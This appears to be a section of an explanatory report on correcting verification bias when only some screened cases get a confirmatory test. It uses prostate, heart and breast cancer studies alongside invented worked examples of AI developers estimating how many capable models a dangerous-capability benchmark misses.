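The best-known attempt to correct this error in a screening test concerns the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) describes a study that Rinaa Punglia and colleagues published that year, using data on 6,691 men screened in St. Louis. Only 705 of them (11%) had a biopsy, because of an antigen level above 2.6 ng/ml, a suspicious physical examination, or both. Punglia's team used data from these 705 men to model how the chance of cancer varied with antigen level, age, race, family history and examination results, then used the model to estimate how many of the men who had no biopsy had cancer.

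Bradley and colleagues report that, at the usual cut-off of 4.1 ng/ml, the correction lowered sensitivity in men under 60 from about 43% to 18% and raised specificity from about 78% to 98%. If the corrected sensitivity is right, this cut-off missed 82% of cancers in this age group.

The odds of sensitivity fell by a factor of about 3.4, and the odds of specificity rose by a factor of about 14. The odds rule predicts both directions, but not the difference in size. That difference probably arose because most men with levels below 4.1 had no biopsy unless an examination raised suspicion, so those who had one probably had more cancer than the rest. In that case the predictive values and the odds ratio are biased too.

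An AI developer would create the same problem by testing the unflagged models that came closest to the trigger score. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring unflagged models include 4 of the 8 missed models. Naive sensitivity is then 24/28, or 86%, which happens to be closer to the true value than the 96% from a random sample. But the negative predictive value is 80% instead of 95%, and the odds ratio is 6 instead of 28.5.

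Punglia's team also concluded that the antigen test separates men with cancer from men without it much better than the uncorrected data suggested. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen man with cancer has a higher antigen level than a randomly chosen man without it. The correction raised it from 0.69 to 0.86 in men under 60. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this result was fragile, because the biopsies had found no cancer in men under 60 with levels below 0.9, and a single case there would have lowered the 0.86 to about 0.78.

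A large American trial of prostate cancer prevention later provided a more direct check. It enrolled men aged 55 or older with antigen levels of 3.0 or less and normal examinations, and tested them every year for seven years. At the end, doctors recommended a biopsy to every man not already diagnosed with cancer, whatever his antigen level. SWOG, the research group that ran the trial, regards these biopsies as a source of unbiased data on cancer risk.

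In 2004 the investigators reported on 2,950 men in the placebo group who had the final biopsy even though their PSA level had never exceeded the 4.0 cut-off and their examinations had always been normal. A flagged-only rule would have sent none of them for a biopsy, yet 449 (15.2%) had cancer. The share with cancer rose with PSA level, from 6.6% of men with levels up to 0.5 to 26.9% of those with levels between 3.1 and 4.0. Only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, the more aggressive kind.

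*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) covered 8,575 men in the placebo group. At the 4.1 cut-off, sensitivity was 20.5% and specificity 93.8%. This supports Punglia's finding that the usual cut-off missed most cancers, but the evidence is imperfect. Only 65% of the men had at least one biopsy, and the trial had excluded men whose levels were already above 3.0, which probably lowered sensitivity. The area under the curve was only 0.678, so the trial does not support the idea that the antigen test was much better overall than it had seemed.

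### What the errors would do in AI evaluation

Overstated sensitivity makes a low score look safer than it is. Suppose an outside evaluator reads that a benchmark has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 54%, and knows that 16% of model versions have the capability. The evaluator would use Bayes' rule to calculate that an unflagged version has a 1.4% chance of having the capability, or about one in 72. The true figure is one in 20. A developer that relied on the same sensitivity and had confirmed the capability in 24 past releases would estimate that the benchmark had missed one more, when it had missed 8.

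Understated specificity makes a flag look like weaker evidence of the capability than it is. The same evaluator would give a flagged version a 29% chance of having the capability, when the true chance is 60%. A manager who believed the lower figure might well question whether flagged models were worth an expensive uplift trial.

The developer's data already contained the correct predictive values, 60% and 95%. The evaluator went wrong by taking accuracy figures from a sample in which 42% of versions had the capability and combining them with a base rate of 16%. Reading the predictive values directly from the rows of the table would have been safer.

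Some errors can be detected without further testing. The share of all models that a benchmark flags is a weighted average of its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate (one minus specificity), so it must lie between the two. In the example, the naive figures imply a share between 46% and 96%, but the benchmark flagged only 20% of versions, so the naive figures can't both be right. The naive figures for the heart scan, the heart ultrasound and the invented cancer scan also fail this check. Smaller errors can pass it, as they would if the developer had tested 80 of the unflagged versions.

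Together, the two errors could lead a developer to change its trigger score in the wrong direction. If the benchmark seems to find nearly every capable model but gives many false alarms, the developer might raise the trigger to save money on confirmatory tests. But the benchmark in the example actually misses a quarter of the capable versions and gives few false alarms, so raising the trigger could only add to the number it misses.

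Based on their corrected figures, Punglia's team instead suggested lowering the cut-off to 2.6, at least for younger men. In an editorial published with the study, Fritz Schröder and Ries Kranse objected that this would lead to more overdiagnosis and possibly more unnecessary treatment. The right cut-off also depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a needless follow-up, so accurate figures alone don't settle the dispute. For AI models, the comparison is between releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and spending money and time on a trial that finds nothing.

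## How can the figures be corrected when some unflagged models were tested?

A developer that has tested a random sample of its unflagged models can remove the bias with simple arithmetic. In the invented population, the correction changes sensitivity from the naive 96% to the true 75%, and specificity from 54% to 90.5%. But the corrected figures are still imprecise if few unflagged models were tested. If the developer tests 20 and finds the capability in one, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 38% to 99%.

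### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes built their correction on the predictive values, which are still correct here. It takes three steps:

1. Calculate the capability rate among the confirmed versions in each row of the table. It is 24/40 (60%) for flagged versions and 1/20 (5%) for unflagged ones.
2. Apply each rate to all the versions in that row, confirmed or not. This gives 24 of the 40 flagged versions and 8 of the 160 unflagged ones.
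3. Fill in the other two cells by subtraction (16 and 152) and calculate accuracy from the rebuilt table. Sensitivity is 24/32, or 75%, and specificity is 152/168, or 90.5%.

Bayes' rule puts the same steps into one formula. If P(capable | flagged) is the share of flagged versions that have the capability, then:

- sensitivity = P(capable | flagged) × P(flagged) ÷ [P(capable | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(capable | unflagged) × P(unflagged)]
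- = (0.60 × 0.20) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 75%

The shares of flagged and unflagged versions (20% and 80%) come from all 200 versions, while the capability rates come only from the 60 that received confirmatory testing. The developer doesn't have to run confirmatory tests on every flagged version. If it had tested a random 20 of the 40 flagged versions and found the capability in 12, the rate would still be 60% and the corrected figures would be the same.

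### How precise is the corrected figure?

Each tested version represents eight unflagged versions, so finding one more or one fewer with the capability changes the estimated total by eight. The table shows what the developer might find by testing a random 20 of the 160 unflagged versions if 8 of the 160 have the capability.

| Missed versions found | Chance of this result | Estimated total missed | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected specificity |
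|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 100% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 40% | 8 | 75% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 16 | 60% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 24 | 50% | 89.5% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 32 or more | 43% or less | 88.9% or less |

The single most likely result gives the right answer, but the developer has a 60% chance of getting a different result. Specificity hardly changes, because the developer knows the exact number of false alarms and most unflagged versions lack the capability.

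The developer sees only one of these rows. If it finds the capability in 1 of 20 versions, the exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Across the 160 unflagged versions, that gives between 0.2 and 40 missed versions, so sensitivity is between 38% and 99% and specificity is between 88% and 91%.

The interval is slightly narrower if the developer cares only about these 160 versions, not future ones. Tang and colleagues treat the unflagged group as a fixed list from which the evaluator draws without replacement. The developer has already found one version on the list with the capability, so the minimum is one, and an exact calculation gives a maximum of 37. Sensitivity is then between 39% and 96%.

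Begg and Greenes's interval formula relies on a normal approximation and here gives a range from 38% to 112%, with an impossible upper limit. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale keeps both limits between 0% and 100%, and Tang's version of that method gives 32% to 95%. In the Begg–Greenes formula, about 95% of the variance comes from the 20 unflagged versions, so the interval would have been less than 1% wider if the developer had run the confirmatory test on only 20 of the 40 flagged versions.

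The same problem occurs in medical studies. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 participants had the confirmatory examination. The examinations found no missed cases, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A study of a heart scan in 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%. With 25 missed cases it would have been 68%, and with 40 it would have been 62%. The precision of the correction depends mainly on how many missed cases the study finds, so screening many models doesn't help much if the developer runs confirmatory tests on few of the unflagged ones.

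### What the developer would have to record

The correction works only if the unflagged models that were tested are typical of the unflagged models that weren't. Statisticians treat the unknown capability of the untested models as missing data and assume that it is "missing at random". Alonzo defines this as meaning that the decision to test a model depends only on recorded data. A developer may therefore test far more flagged models than unflagged ones, as long as it has recorded the flags and nothing else affects the choice.

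If other things did affect the choice, the analyst can adjust for them, but only by knowing what they were. De Groot and colleagues warn that extending the Begg–Greenes method beyond the first test's result requires exact knowledge of why some cases were verified and others were not. For an AI developer, that would mean keeping a record of:

- every version that took the proxy benchmark, including those that went no further
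- each version's score, along with the edition of the benchmark and the trigger in force at the time
- other facts that influenced the decision, such as the model's size, its intended users or a worrying result elsewhere
- the reason for each decision, including decisions not to test.

Decisions not to test are probably the hardest to document. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive because it is unsure about a model. To adjust for that, an analyst would need to know how unsure the group was about every model, including those it let through. Choosing which unflagged models to test at random avoids this problem. Without random selection, an unrecorded reason for testing some models and not others can make the corrected figure badly wrong, as probably happened with the heart ultrasound study.

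### Weighting the confirmed models

Inverse probability weighting is another way to make the correction. It weights each tested version by the inverse of its chance of being tested, so that it also represents similar untested versions. A flagged version was certain to be tested, so it counts once. An unflagged version had a one in eight chance, so each one tested counts eight times. The one missed version becomes 8 and the 19 correct negatives become 152, which gives the same table as before.

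The two methods must agree when only the flag affects which versions are confirmed, because each weight is the number of versions in a row divided by the number confirmed. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared them on simulated patients in 24 settings that varied in sample size, test accuracy and how common the disease was. The average estimates were identical to three decimal places in every setting.

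Weighting is especially convenient when the developer has deliberately tested some kinds of unflagged model more than others. Suppose 4 of the 8 missed versions are among the 20 largest unflagged versions, and the other 4 are among the remaining 140. The developer runs the confirmatory test on all 20 large versions and finds 4 with the capability. It also tests a random 35 of the other 140 and finds 1.

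| Unflagged versions | Total | Confirmed | Found to have the capability | Weight | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Other | 140 | 35 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The weighted total is 8, so sensitivity is again 75%. If the developer ignored size and applied the overall rate of 5/55 to all 160 versions, it would estimate 14.5 missed versions and a sensitivity of 62%. That sensitivity estimate is too low because the confirmed group contains too many large models.

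The Begg–Greenes method can also account for size by calculating a capability rate for each combination of flag and size. But adding more factors quickly increases the number of combinations: three size classes and four developers make 12 groups of unflagged models, so 20 tests would average fewer than two per group. Analysts then usually use logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once. They can use it to predict each model's chance of having the capability, for the Begg–Greenes method, or its chance of getting the confirmatory test, for weighting.

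In their tutorial on the 2,688 heart-scan patients, Arifin and Yusof added one such fact, whether the patient was 60 or older. Corrected sensitivity rose from 82% to 84%, a small change compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval without age ran from 68% to 93%. Only 5 of the 44 patients who had a negative scan and received the confirmatory test had the disease.

Regression can't correct the figures for a group that had no chance of being tested. If a developer never runs confirmatory tests on small models, no tested model can represent them, whatever its weight. A very low chance of testing also causes problems, because a tested model that had a 2% chance of selection counts 50 times, and one such model could determine the whole estimate.

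### Multiple imputation and the dispute over it

Multiple imputation fills in the missing results instead of reweighting the known ones. The analyst makes several copies of the data and, in each, randomly assigns a status to each of the 140 untested versions using a plausible capability rate. The rate varies between copies because a result of 1 in 20 is only weak evidence of the true rate. In one copy the rate might be 3%, which adds about 4 missed versions to the one already found and gives a sensitivity of 83%. In another it might be 11%, which adds about 15 and lowers the sensitivity to 60%.

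The final estimate is the average of the estimates from all the copies. Its variance is the average variance within a copy plus the variance between copies multiplied by 1 + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of copies. The second term reflects the developer's uncertainty about the untested versions.

Harel and Zhou (2005), in *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias*, argued that multiple imputation was much better than the Begg–Greenes method. Harel and Zhou (2006), a journal article with the same title, also reported better confidence intervals for imputation. They drew partly on a study of 900 patients who had a light scan for breast cancer, only 88 of whom had a biopsy. In the 2005 paper, they estimated the scan's sensitivity at 71% or 72% by imputation and 28% by Begg–Greenes, and judged the lower figure badly wrong.

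The higher figure was wrong. De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, found that multiple imputation and the Begg–Greenes method gave similar results, and traced the reported difference to a computational error. Harel and Zhou (2008), in *Correction*, acknowledged that a typing mistake in their code had added up columns instead of rows, so the supposed sensitivity was the positive predictive value. The corrected imputation estimates were 29% or 30%, and Begg–Greenes gave 29%.

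Harel and Zhou maintained that their conclusions still held because the mistake had not affected the simulations behind them. In the 2005 simulations with 50 patients, the 95% intervals from Begg–Greenes contained the true sensitivity 56% of the time, compared with 94% for the best imputation method. However, the Begg–Greenes estimates were closer on average to the true sensitivity of 90%, averaging 90.6% compared with 87.2% for the imputation method.

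Coverage was poor because many samples contained no confirmed false negatives. In these simulations, each patient had a 1.6% chance of being one, so 45% of samples of 50 patients would contain none. The Begg–Greenes sensitivity is then 100%, and the usual formula can't give a sensible interval. The remaining 55% of samples is close to the observed coverage of 56%. When Harel and Zhou raised the true sensitivity to 95%, coverage was 33%, the same as the calculated share of samples with a confirmed false negative.

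The simulations mostly show that the standard interval fails when nobody has found a missed case. An exact interval solves that problem without imputation. Imputation didn't always produce good intervals either. With 200 patients and a true sensitivity of 90%, three of the five imputation methods had coverage of 79% or 80%, slightly below the 82% for Begg–Greenes.

Later comparisons have mostly found little difference between the methods. Alonzo reports that de Groot's team compared them in 2011 and recommended imputation when the reasons for verification are complicated or unknown. Imputation makes it easier to include many recorded facts, but the ordinary version assumes that data are missing at random, so it can't adjust for a reason that nobody recorded.

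The table below gives sensitivity estimates from three medical studies and one of Arifin and Yusof's simulations. The figures for the liver and breast light scans also come from Arifin and Yusof. Those for the needle test, which examines cells drawn from a breast lump, come from *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*.

| Data | Naive | Begg–Greenes | Weighting | Multiple imputation |
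|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver scan, 344 of 650 patients verified | 89.5% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Breast light scan, 88 of 900 verified | 78.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 27.9% |
| Breast needle test | 97% | 86% | – | 87% |
| Simulation, 200 patients, true sensitivity 90% | 90.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 77.7% |

The simulation, with 200 cases of which 10% have the disease, is the closest of the four to an AI developer's position. It seems to favour the naive figure largely because Arifin and Yusof discarded every simulated data set with an empty cell, including those in which verification found no missed cases. This lowered the average sensitivity, to 87.4% even when every patient was verified, and happened to cancel the naive figure's upward bias. With 1,000 patients, Begg–Greenes gave 90.1%, imputation 88.7% and the naive method 94.8%.

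Imputation was still the furthest from the true values in the small sample, and Arifin and Yusof could not explain why. They also proposed two resampling methods. Neither improved much on Begg–Greenes, and both gave sensitivity estimates that varied more from sample to sample in every setting.

The choice of imputation model can also determine the corrected figures. In a prostate screening study, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* tried imputation with penalised logistic regression, which limits extreme estimates when data are sparse. The imputation assigned clinically significant cancer to none of the unverified men, so the sensitivity estimates were similar to the uncorrected ones. This may have been right for men at ordinary risk. But if a developer's imputation assigns the capability to none of the untested AI models, the developer should check whether the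 data or the imputation model's assumptions produced that result.

### Correcting the whole curve

A flag reduces a benchmark score to yes or no. To choose the cut-off for flagging, a developer needs to know the benchmark's accuracy at every possible cut-off. The usual way to show this is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off falls. Alonzo notes that the naive curve, drawn without correction from only the models that received confirmatory testing, usually makes the benchmark look worse overall but can make it look better.

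In *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, Alonzo and Pepe (2005) adapted the corrections to the whole ROC curve. Their simplest estimator predicts each model's probability of having the capability from its score and other recorded facts. Sensitivity at a cut-off is then the sum of these probabilities for the models scoring above it, divided by the sum for all models. A variant uses the actual result for models that have one and the predicted probability for the rest. A weighted estimator uses only the confirmed models, as before.

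The example with 20 large versions illustrates this if those 20 are replaced by the 20 unflagged versions with the highest scores. The developer has run the confirmatory test on all 20 and on a random 35 of the other unflagged versions, so it can estimate what would happen if it lowered the trigger to include the 20.

| | Naive sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity | Naive false-alarm rate | Corrected false-alarm rate |
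|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trigger | 83% | 75% | 24% | 9.5% |
| Lower trigger | 97% | 87.5% | 48% | 19% |

The lower trigger would flag nearly half of the harmless versions according to the naive figures, but only 19% after correction. Using it would catch 4 of the 8 missed versions and require 20 more confirmatory tests. The area under the curve, drawn with straight lines between these points, is 0.82 before correction and 0.87 after.

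Alonzo and Pepe also proposed a doubly robust estimator, which combines prediction with weighting. It begins with the predicted number of missed models, then uses the confirmed ones to correct the prediction. For the original 20 random tests, the estimate is:

- predicted missed among all 160 + weight × (missed found among the 20 − missed predicted among the 20)

"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right, in a large enough sample, as long as either the predictions or the weights are right. This holds exactly in the worked example because the true rate is 5% and the true weight is 8.

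| Predicted rate | Weight | Calculation | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 8 + 8 × (1 − 1) | 8 |
| 20% (wrong) | 8 | 32 + 8 × (1 − 4) | 8 |
| 5% | 4 (wrong) | 8 + 4 × (1 − 1) | 8 |
| 20% (wrong) | 4 (wrong) | 32 + 4 × (1 − 4) | 20 |

Alonzo recommends this estimator for practical use. A developer that chooses at random which unflagged models to test knows the sampling weights, so even a poor prediction won't bias the result.

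Correction doesn't solve the shortage of missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation of 5,000 patients in which the true area under the curve was 0.75 and about 10% of patients were verified. In five runs on the same patients, the doubly robust estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.86, and the simpler Begg–Greenes estimates varied just as much. Across 2,000 runs of the Begg–Greenes version, the middle 95% of estimates lay between 0.58 and 0.86. When 60% of patients were verified, that range narrowed to between 0.71 and 0.79.

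If a developer has not run confirmatory tests on any model that scored under 30%, the part of the curve for cut-offs below 30% has to be extrapolated from higher scores.

### What works with a few dozen models

When only one of 60 confirmed versions was missed, the Begg–Greenes method with an exact interval is probably the best choice. Weighting works just as well if the developer chose the testing fractions in advance, and it can account for one or two broad groups. Regression, and therefore most methods for a full ROC curve, needs more data, because one missed version isn't enough to estimate how size, developer and score together affect a model's chance of being missed.

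Bootstrapping is also unreliable here. It estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples, with replacement, from the confirmed cases. About 36% of samples from the 20 unflagged versions would leave out the only missed version and so give a sensitivity of 100%. If the developer had found no missed versions, every sample would give 100%.

Tang and colleagues provide an exact limit for the case where none of the 20 versions given confirmatory testing had the capability. As many as 25 of the 160 versions could still have it and have been missed, so sensitivity could be as low as 49%. This limit is much more informative than a corrected estimate of 100% with no interval.

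A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a statement of which capability rates seemed plausible before the tests. In their tutorial, Arifin and Yusof list expert opinion and previous research as possible sources. A convenient prior is one that works like a number of earlier tests. Suppose the developer has good reason to treat its existing knowledge as equivalent to testing 40 similar unflagged models and finding the capability in 2. Adding the new result of 1 in 20 gives 3 in 60. The estimated rate is still 5%, but the 95% range for sensitivity narrows from 38%–99% to 56%–93%.

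With so few data, any choice of prior affects the estimates. The Jeffreys prior, which Harel and Zhou used because it is meant to express ignorance, adds half a model with the capability and half a model without it. This raises the estimated rate from 5% to 7.1% and lowers the estimated sensitivity from 75% to 68%. One advantage of this prior is that when the developer finds no missed versions, the estimated sensitivity is 86% instead of an implausible 100%.

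A confident prior can far outweigh the test results. If the developer starts with a prior equivalent to 200 tests that found only one missed model, the same result of 1 in 20 gives a sensitivity of 94%. Readers would need to know that ten-elevenths of the evidence behind that figure was the developer's prior opinion.

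## What can be said when no unflagged model was tested, or the choice was not random?

If a developer has run no confirmatory tests on unflagged models, its data are compatible with almost any sensitivity. In the invented population, 24 of the 40 flagged versions have the capability, and anywhere from none to all of the 160 unflagged versions could have it too. Sensitivity is therefore between 13% (24/184) and 100% (24/24), and specificity is between 0% and 91% (160/176). No statistical method can narrow these ranges without a further assumption.

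### What the flagged models alone can rule out

Both figures depend on the same unknown number, so they move together.

| Missed versions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.9% |
| 8 (the true number) | 75% | 90.5% |
| 40 | 37.5% | 88.2% |
| 96 | 20% | 80% |
| 160 | 13% | 0% |

Specificity is fairly certain unless the capability is common among unflagged versions. If a quarter of them had it, specificity would still be 88%, but sensitivity would fall to 37.5%.

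*A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (Kosinski and Barnhart, 2003) calls the set of all pairs that fit the data the "test ignorance region". Here the region is a single curve, because the developer ran the confirmatory test on every flagged version. If it had left some flagged versions untested too, the region would be an area between two curves.

The region is wide, but the one Alonzo draws for the heart ultrasound study still excludes the naive estimates of 74% sensitivity and 65% specificity. Given that study's counts, sensitivity can be 74% only if specificity is at least 91%.

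A mild assumption narrows the range a little. If unflagged versions are no more likely to have the capability than flagged ones, at most 60% of them have it, and sensitivity is at least 20%. If the developer assumes that at most 10% of unflagged versions have it, sensitivity is at least 60%. That bound is much more useful, but the developer would have to defend the 10% assumption, because it doesn't come from any test.

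### Comparing two benchmarks

A developer can find out which of two benchmarks is more sensitive, without knowing the sensitivity of either, by running both on every version and then running the confirmatory test on every version that at least one benchmark flags. Alonzo and Kittelson (2006), in *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests*, call this a paired screen-positive design. Nobody knows the total number of capable versions, but it is the same for both benchmarks, so it cancels out of the ratio of their sensitivities.

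Suppose benchmark A is the original and benchmark B is new. B flags 30 of the 200 versions, including 14 that A did not flag.

| | Has the capability | Lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Flagged by A only | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Flagged by B only | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Flagged by neither | ? | ? | 146 |

B catches 20 capable versions and A catches 24, so B's sensitivity is 20/24, or 83%, of A's. B raises 10 false alarms and A raises 16, so B's false-alarm rate is 63% of A's. Replacing A with B would mean catching four fewer capable versions and running six fewer unnecessary confirmatory tests. The developer can weigh that trade-off without knowing how many capable versions both benchmarks missed.

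But the ratio would be the same if the sensitivities were 75% and 62.5% or 15% and 12.5%. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) compare this to a case–control study, which can show that smokers are several times as likely as non-smokers to get a disease but not how likely either group is to get it. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997) also note that this design gives no unbiased estimate of either test's rates, in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*.

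Small numbers are a problem here too. The benchmarks disagree on 14 capable versions, of which A flags 9 and B flags the other 5. If the two were equally sensitive, a split at least that uneven would happen 42% of the time, by the exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where two tests disagree.

The comparison is also unfair if the developer does not test the 14 versions that only B flagged. The developer then has results only for versions that A flagged, so A necessarily flagged all 24 of the capable ones. B flagged 15 of them, which makes it look 63% as sensitive as A instead of 83%. With this method, a new benchmark could never look more sensitive than the old one, however good it was.

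Confirming those 14 versions also puts an upper limit on A's sensitivity. Five of them have the capability, so A missed at least five, and its sensitivity can't be higher than 24/29, or 83%. This limit requires no assumption about the versions that neither benchmark flagged.

### Estimating what both benchmarks missed

Capture–recapture methods go further and estimate the number of capable versions that both benchmarks missed. Ecologists use them to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Here, A flagged 15 of the 20 capable versions that B caught, or 75%. If A catches 75% of all capable versions, the 24 it flagged imply a total of 24/0.75, or 32. The two benchmarks together caught 29, so the estimate is that both missed 3, which is the true number.

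Goldberg and Wittes (1978), in *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening*, developed such methods for screening programmes that don't fully follow up people who test negative. They could check the method on data from a breast cancer programme with four examinations about a year apart, because the programme had followed everyone for a long time. The results supported the method.

This estimate has a narrower range than the one from random testing because it assumes that the benchmarks are independent, meaning that a capable version flagged by B is no more likely than any other capable version to be flagged by A. Under that assumption, the usual formula gives a 95% range of up to about 36 capable versions. The developer has already found 29, so A's sensitivity would be between 66% and 83%. Testing a random 20 unflagged versions and finding one with the capability gave a range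 of 38% to 99%.

That is doubtful for AI benchmarks, because two sets of written biology questions would probably both underrate a model that coaches novices well but does poorly in exams, or one whose testers had not got its best performance out of it. Suppose that A and B still catch 24 and 20 capable versions, but 19 of B's 20 are also among A's. The estimated total is then 24 × 20/19, or about 25, which makes A's sensitivity 95%. In fact both benchmarks missed the same 7 capable versions, and A's sensitivity is still 75%.

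When benchmarks share blind spots, the method tends to overestimate sensitivity, so its estimate is best read as an upper limit. Pairing written questions with a very different test, such as a simulated laboratory task, would probably reduce the error.

Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, found that screening data often don't support the assumption that the two tests are independent. They proposed two estimators that allow the tests to be associated, as long as the association takes the same form in people with and without the disease. The false alarms then help to estimate that association. Suppose that, in the second example, A and B share 6 false alarms, where chance alone would produce about one. If the odds ratio linking the two benchmarks is the same for capable and harmless versions, then both benchmarks missed the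 same 6 or so capable versions, and A's estimated sensitivity is 78%, close to the true value.

But if the false alarms had overlapped only by chance, the adjusted estimate would still have been 95%. It isn't obvious why the overlap in false alarms should match the overlap in misses. Two benchmarks might share false alarms because the questions from both had leaked into a model's training data, and share misses for a different reason.

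### Borrowing a rate from elsewhere

A developer could also take the missing number from someone who has measured it. *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses* (de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2012) did something like this with 17 studies that compared a cheap staining test for HER-2-positive breast cancer with a more expensive genetic test, which served as the reference. Eight of the studies over-represented patients with ambiguous or positive staining. The analysis therefore took the distribution of staining results from only the other nine, but used all 17 to estimate the share of patients at each staining level who had a positive genetic test. The results were similar to those from the nine unbiased studies alone, but more precise.

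An AI developer that has run no confirmatory tests on unflagged models knows how many models its benchmark flagged, but not what share of the unflagged ones have the capability. It would have to take that rate from another organisation that used the same benchmark and trigger, and also ran confirmatory tests on some low scorers.

The breast cancer studies suggest how risky this could be. The pooled rate of disease among patients with negative staining was 3%, but the rates in individual studies ranged from 0% to 14.9%. Applied to the 160 unflagged versions, the pooled rate gives about 5 missed versions and a sensitivity of 83%. The lowest and highest rates give sensitivities of 100% and 50%. Chance accounts for part of the spread, since several of the studies were small. With AI, a rate measured on last year's models will also probably be too low for this year's, because more of the newer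 ones will have the capability.

### When suspicion decides which models get tested

Testing some unflagged models doesn't solve the problem if nobody recorded why they were chosen. A red-teamer, someone who probes a model for dangerous behaviour, may have had a bad feeling about one of them. Or the company may have expected to launch one commercially and wanted to be sure about it. Here are three ways the developer might pick 20 of the 160 unflagged versions, 8 of which have the capability.

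| How the developer chose the 20 | Found to have the capability | Estimated missed | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (expected result) | 1 | 8 | 75% |
| Red-teamers' suspicions | 4 | 32 | 43% |
| Expected launch | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the 20 versions that the red-teamers chose included half of the missed ones, and the correction treated those 20 as typical of all 160. In the third row, all 8 missed versions were internal research models that the company never planned to sell. The launch rule could just as easily have caused the opposite error if the versions due for launch had been the strongest.

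The analyst sees only one of these rows. The standard correction assumes that results are missing at random, and de Groot and colleagues pointed out in their 2011 review that analysts can't test this with the data at hand, because the test would require the information that nobody recorded. Alonzo describes regression models that seem to offer a test by estimating whether disease itself affected who was verified. But these models need several tests or other recorded facts about each case, and the reliability of their answer depends on the form of the regression. Kosinski and Barnhart say that any such adjustment involves "ultimately uncheckable assumptions".

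### Trying different strengths of selection

Since the analyst can't measure how strongly suspicion affected the choice, the usual advice is to try a range of values for that effect and see how much the answer changes. Alonzo describes Zhou's version of the Begg–Greenes method, which does this with a selection ratio. For unflagged models, this is the chance that a capable model gets the confirmatory test divided by the chance that a harmless one does. Dividing the odds of capability among the tested unflagged models by this ratio gives the true odds among all unflagged models.

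Of the red-teamers' 20 versions, 4 had the capability and 16 did not, so the observed odds are 4/16, or 0.25. The true ratio is 4/8 divided by 16/152, or 4.75. Dividing 0.25 by 4.75 gives odds of 1 to 19, which is 8 versions in 160.

| Assumed selection ratio | Estimated missed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 31% | 87% |
| 1 (missing at random) | 32 | 43% | 89% |
| 2 | 18 | 57% | 90% |
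| 4.75 (true value) | 8 | 75% | 90.5% |
| 9.75 (highest possible) | 4 | 86% | 91% |

The ratio can't exceed 9.75, because at that point the developer has found every missed version. At the other extreme, all 140 untested versions have the capability and sensitivity is 14%. The 20 confirmatory tests have narrowed the possible range for sensitivity only from 13%–100% to 14%–86%. Testing 20 randomly chosen versions would have cost the same and justified a proper confidence interval.

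To do better, the developer has to assume something about the ratio. If suspicion made capable versions between one and five times as likely to be tested, sensitivity is between 43% and 76%. Bayesian methods are similar but assign a probability to each possible ratio.

The flagged models could provide some evidence. Suppose the red-teamers had written down their suspicions about the 40 flagged versions before the confirmatory results came in, and had suspected 12 of the 24 capable ones and 2 of the 16 harmless ones. They would then have suspected capable versions at 4 times the rate of harmless ones, which would put sensitivity at 72%. This assumes that red-teamers judge low scorers as accurately as high scorers, which may not be true, especially if they had seen the scores.

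The same calculation can give higher estimates for the heart ultrasound study, whose corrected sensitivity of 24% looked too low. If, among patients with negative scans, doctors were five times as likely to send those with the disease for angiography as those without it, sensitivity would be 47%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 62%. Both figures assume that doctors did not select this way among patients with positive scans.

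### Learning from decision-makers who differ

Researchers who study courts and banks have a similar problem. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit a crime while on bail only if the judge grants bail. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. An algorithm then picks the riskiest of these to jail until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst can compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

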